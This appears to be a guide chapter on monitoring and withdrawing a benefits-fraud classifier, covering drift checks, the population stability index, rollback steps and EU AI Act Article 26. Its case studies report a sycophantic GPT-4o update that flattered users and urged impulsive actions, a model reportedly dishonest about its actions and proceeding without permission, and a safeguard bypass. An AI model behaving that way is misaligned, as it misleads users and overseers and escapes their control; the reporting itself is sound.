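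After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous evaluation of its live systems. Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product around the model caused the problems. One was an instruction, added on 16 April, that told Claude to be less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, it made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

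In 2026, too, Anthropic's evaluations and its staff's use did not reproduce the problems at first. In both years, users noticed before the company understood what was wrong. The benefits agency should therefore give caseworkers an easy way to report a strange summary, and save the time and request number with each report so that the provider can find out which server and settings produced the summary.

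## Monitoring an approved model and withdrawing it

Version 7 could become unfit for use even while it still matches its approved hashes. Chitra approved it on evidence from past claims, and new claims may not resemble them. If a large employer closes, thousands of people may claim benefits for the first time, with work histories unlike any in Ana's training data.

The relationship between a claim's details and whether the claim is fraudulent can also change. People who submit false claims may learn which details attract attention and avoid them, so a kind of claim that used to be honest is now often fraudulent. This is called concept drift, which the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) defines as a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts. A manager might also start using the scores to choose whose homes to visit,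 a use that Ben never tested. None of these changes alters a file, so every hash still matches.

### How soon each problem shows

| Signal | Example | When the agency could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | More first-time claimants | Within days, from the claims alone |
| Performance loss | Fewer flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent | When investigators finish, perhaps two months later |
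| Harm reports | A claimant could not pay her rent during an investigation | Between the next day and several years later, if she complains at all |

Drift in a model's input data is the earliest signal of a problem, but also the weakest evidence of one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender's model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender then checks everyone's credit for its marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A drift check would raise an alarm, but someone would have to investigate whether the customers had changed or only the measurement.

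Drift checks can also miss a real decline. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated changes in mental-health data, during which a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No monitor that worked without true outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that received the outcomes without delay raised an alarm soon after the decline began, but with realistic delays of months or years, it raised none before the simulation ended.

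Investigations will eventually show version 7's precision, but they will reveal little about the frauds it misses. About 15 of the 9,800 unflagged claims each month are fraudulent, so Ben would have to investigate about 6,500 of them at random to find ten. He would do better to sample the 700 claims that scored between 0.60 and 0.80. By Ana's figures, these contain ten frauds, so a sample of 210 should include about three.

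Some tools estimate a model's performance from its confidence scores before the outcomes arrive. If a model gives 100 claims a score of 0.90, the tool assumes that about 90 are fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that concept drift breaks this assumption and usually makes the estimates too high. The assumption already fails for version 7, because every flagged claim scores above 0.80 but only 42.5 per cent are fraudulent. Ana would have to rescale the scores before using such a tool, and even then Ben should not rely on the estimates after a change in how people commit fraud.

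Harm reports are few, and they over-represent people who know how to complain. But they can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, so the agency should send complaints about investigations to Ben as well as to the complaints office.

### The population stability index

Lenders often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of people in each band of an input or a score with the share when the model was built:

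PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the expected share in band *i*, aᵢ is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose Ben divides version 7's scores into three bands. When he reviewed the model, they held 50, 30 and 20 per cent of claims, and they now hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
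| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Top | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and more than 0.25 means a substantial change. Ben's PSI is about 0.06, so there is no alert, even though the top band has grown by half.

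If the number of claims above 0.80 grew in the same proportion, version 7 would flag 300 people a month instead of 200. At three hours per investigation, the agency would need almost two more full-time investigators. The PSI would be even less sensitive with only two bands, flagged and not flagged. A rise from 2 to 3 per cent flagged gives a PSI of about 0.004, and the classifier would have to flag about 860 people a month before the PSI reached 0.1. The PSI gives little weight to small bands, and the people whom version 7 affects most are all in a small band.

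Du Pisanie and colleagues note that rules of thumb such as 0.1 are hard to justify statistically. With the usual alternative, a significance test, even a trivial change can look significant in a large sample. In a small sample, chance alone can push the PSI over the limit. If Ben used ten equal bands and only 100 claims from one district, he would get a PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time even with no real change. Chance can also hide a shift. In one simulation in *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards*, the average PSI was above 0.25, but 27.5 per cent of the samples had a PSI below that limit.

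Chitra should therefore also see a count she can interpret without a rule of thumb, such as the number of people flagged each month. She may not know whether 0.06 is a lot, but she knows what another 100 investigations would mean for claimants and staff. She also needs the total number of claims, because 240 flags among 12,000 claims is the same rate as 200 among 10,000. The count can stay at 200 while the mix of people flagged changes, which is one reason her approval requires a monthly flag rate for disabled claimants.

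### Automatic stops and human decisions

Software can stop a classifier within seconds, while Chitra may need a day to read the evidence. The effect of that delay depends on the fault. Version 7 normally flags about ten people per working day. A day's delay affects perhaps a few extra people if its precision is slowly declining, but about 500 if a new claim form makes it flag everyone.

A withdrawal rule raises many more false alarms when it uses less data. Suppose Chitra has agreed to withdraw version 7 if fewer than 30 per cent of flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. If software applied that rule to ten finished investigations a day, it would stop a healthy version 7 about one working day in eight. If it applied the rule to a month's 200 investigations, it would almost never stop a healthy version by chance, but it would take a month to react.

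The agency could set an automatic limit of 40 flags a day and leave smaller changes to Chitra. A faulty form that affected every claim would reach that limit within about an hour, but an ordinary busy day almost never would. The software should hold the flags in a queue rather than discard them, so that a false alarm causes only a delay. Someone could still trigger the limit deliberately by submitting many suspicious-looking claims, which is another reason to alert a person at once.

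*MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that checks separately for sudden and gradual changes. Every four hours, the monitor compares the latest quality score with the average for the past seven days. A fall of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a fall of 2.5 points triggers a critical alert. A rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because a sudden improvement is more likely to come from bad data than from a better system.

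The second check compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warns when the gap reaches 1 point. The first check can miss a slow decline because the seven-day average falls along with the scores. If quality fell by 0.1 points a day, the latest score would be only about 0.35 points below the seven-day average, and the first check would never warn. After a month, the two averages would be about 1.15 points apart, enough for the second check to warn.

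### Withdrawing version 7, step by step

1. **Trigger.** Chitra and Ben agree before deployment on what will start a withdrawal, such as precision below 30 per cent, a rise of half in the number of people flagged, or a credible report of serious harm. A trigger can lead to an immediate pause or to a decision within a set time.
2. **Authority.** The duty engineer can pause the classifier at any hour, and Ben can ask for a pause. Only Chitra or her deputy can withdraw the approval or end the pause. Stopping should be easier than restarting, because a mistaken pause is usually cheaper than a mistaken restart. A federal agency would have no choice if version 7 no longer met OMB's minimum practices, since it must then discontinue the use.
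3. **Stopping traffic.** The engineer stops new claims from reaching version 7, including those in overnight batches, and holds flagged claims that no investigator has opened. A test claim confirms that no score comes back. Chitra also adds version 7 to the list of withdrawn approvals, or the next automatic restart could bring it back.
4. **Rollback or manual fallback.** The engineer restores version 6, which some registries do automatically when an approver rejects the current version. If version 6 is unsuitable, staff choose claims without a classifier.
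5. **Decisions already made.** Ben lists every claim that the fault could have affected since it *began*, not since someone noticed it. If that was six weeks ago, version 7 has flagged about 280 people. Staff lift any unjustified suspensions and tell the claimants what went wrong.
6. **Re-approval.** Ana registers the repair as version 8. Ben repeats the test that would have caught the fault, along with any other tests the repair could affect, and Chitra decides again. If the cause was outside the files, such as a broken claim form, version 7 can return unchanged, but she should record why it is now safe.

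Agencies are perhaps most likely to neglect the fifth step, because the servers look healthy again once the fourth is finished. The fifth step requires a log of which version scored each claim and when. Ana also needs the list, because outcomes from a faulty period could distort the data she uses to train version 8.

Manual fallback also has drawbacks. If investigators opened 200 claims at random each month, they would find about two frauds instead of 85 and investigate 198 honest people instead of 115. Referrals from experienced caseworkers would probably work better, but the agency won't know how much better unless it tries them before an emergency.

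### When rollback is unsafe or impossible

Rollback works best when the organisation caused the problem by changing something. If the world has changed instead, version 6 will probably do no better than version 7, and it may do worse because Ana trained it on older claims. Even after a successful rollback, on the figures Chitra saw, version 6 flags 50 more honest claimants a month than version 7 and misses ten more frauds.

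The systems around the model may also have changed. Suppose the agency switched from recording monthly income to recording weekly income when it introduced version 7. Version 6 would still run, but it would treat each weekly figure as a month's income and produce plausible but wrong scores. Sometimes the old version is no longer available because someone has deleted its files or, if the model is rented, the provider has retired it. The old version may also have a security flaw that the new one fixed.

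An agency can find most of these problems in advance by running version 6 on a sample of current claims every month. It can also release new versions so that they are easier to reverse. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) mentions two common methods. A canary deployment sends a small share of requests to the new version first, and a blue/green deployment keeps the old version ready so that engineers can switch back quickly. A canary deployment would suit version 7 because a fault would affect one district before the whole country.

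Sometimes engineers have to roll back the software around the model instead of the model itself. In August 2025, Anthropic rolled back an update to its serving software that had degraded some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to a notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a method that automatically chooses among those three responses. On all five data streams where the paper could make the comparison, the method retrained fewer times than a simpler alternative before the first deliberate change. But fewer early retrains did not reliably lead to better overall results, so there is little reason yet to let such software decide about people's benefits.

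### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what happened.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

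Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. Despite the testers' doubts, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

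The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that has learned to please users will do well when users rate how pleased they are. The expert testers' doubts were vague, but they were more independent of that feedback.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the rollback could not undo the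 effects of advice that users had already followed.

A hash check would have found nothing wrong, since OpenAI deployed the model it meant to. The company changed its approval process. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and could block a launch over deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be to let Ben delay version 7 because its scores for seasonal workers look odd, before he can prove that anything is wrong.

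### Later cases in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is some evidence that OpenAI now lets bad behaviour block a release, as it promised in 2025, but one such decision does not show how it handles closer cases.

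Noticing a fault can take much longer than reversing it. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, the first of three changes that made the product worse, and did not reverse the change until 7 April. Users complained soon afterwards, but their reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The second change overlapped with the first, and each of the three affected different users at different times. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases, and a waiting period for changes that might make answers worse.

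The authority to withdraw a model can also lie outside the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately. Its other models stayed available as a fallback. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

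Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. The benefits agency could face the same problem on a smaller scale if version 7 were faulty only for seasonal workers. The agency could exempt them and keep using version 7 for everyone else, but only if its records showed who they were.

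### What Article 26 will require in the EU

According to the European Commission's text, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which the Act calls deployers, to monitor those systems in line with their instructions for use. If deployers have reason to consider that using a system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

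"Reason to consider" is a fairly low threshold, so Chitra should not wait for the results of a two-month investigation if Ben has credible evidence of harm. Article 26 does not set out what a deployer must do before it resumes use. An agency that built its own classifier would be both provider and deployer, so the authority would be the only outside party to warn.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for version 7, because Ben would need older logs to list everyone affected by a long-running fault.

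For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, and only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing updated October 2026).

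A system already in service on that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. But if it is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. An agency in the EU that kept version 7 unchanged might therefore have until then to comply, while a redesigned version 8 could make the duties apply sooner.

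It is also debatable whether version 7 is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Version 7 only selects claims for investigation, and Chitra's conditions forbid staff to suspend a payment because of a score alone. If staff began to ignore that condition, the agency would find it much harder to argue that Article 26 did not apply.
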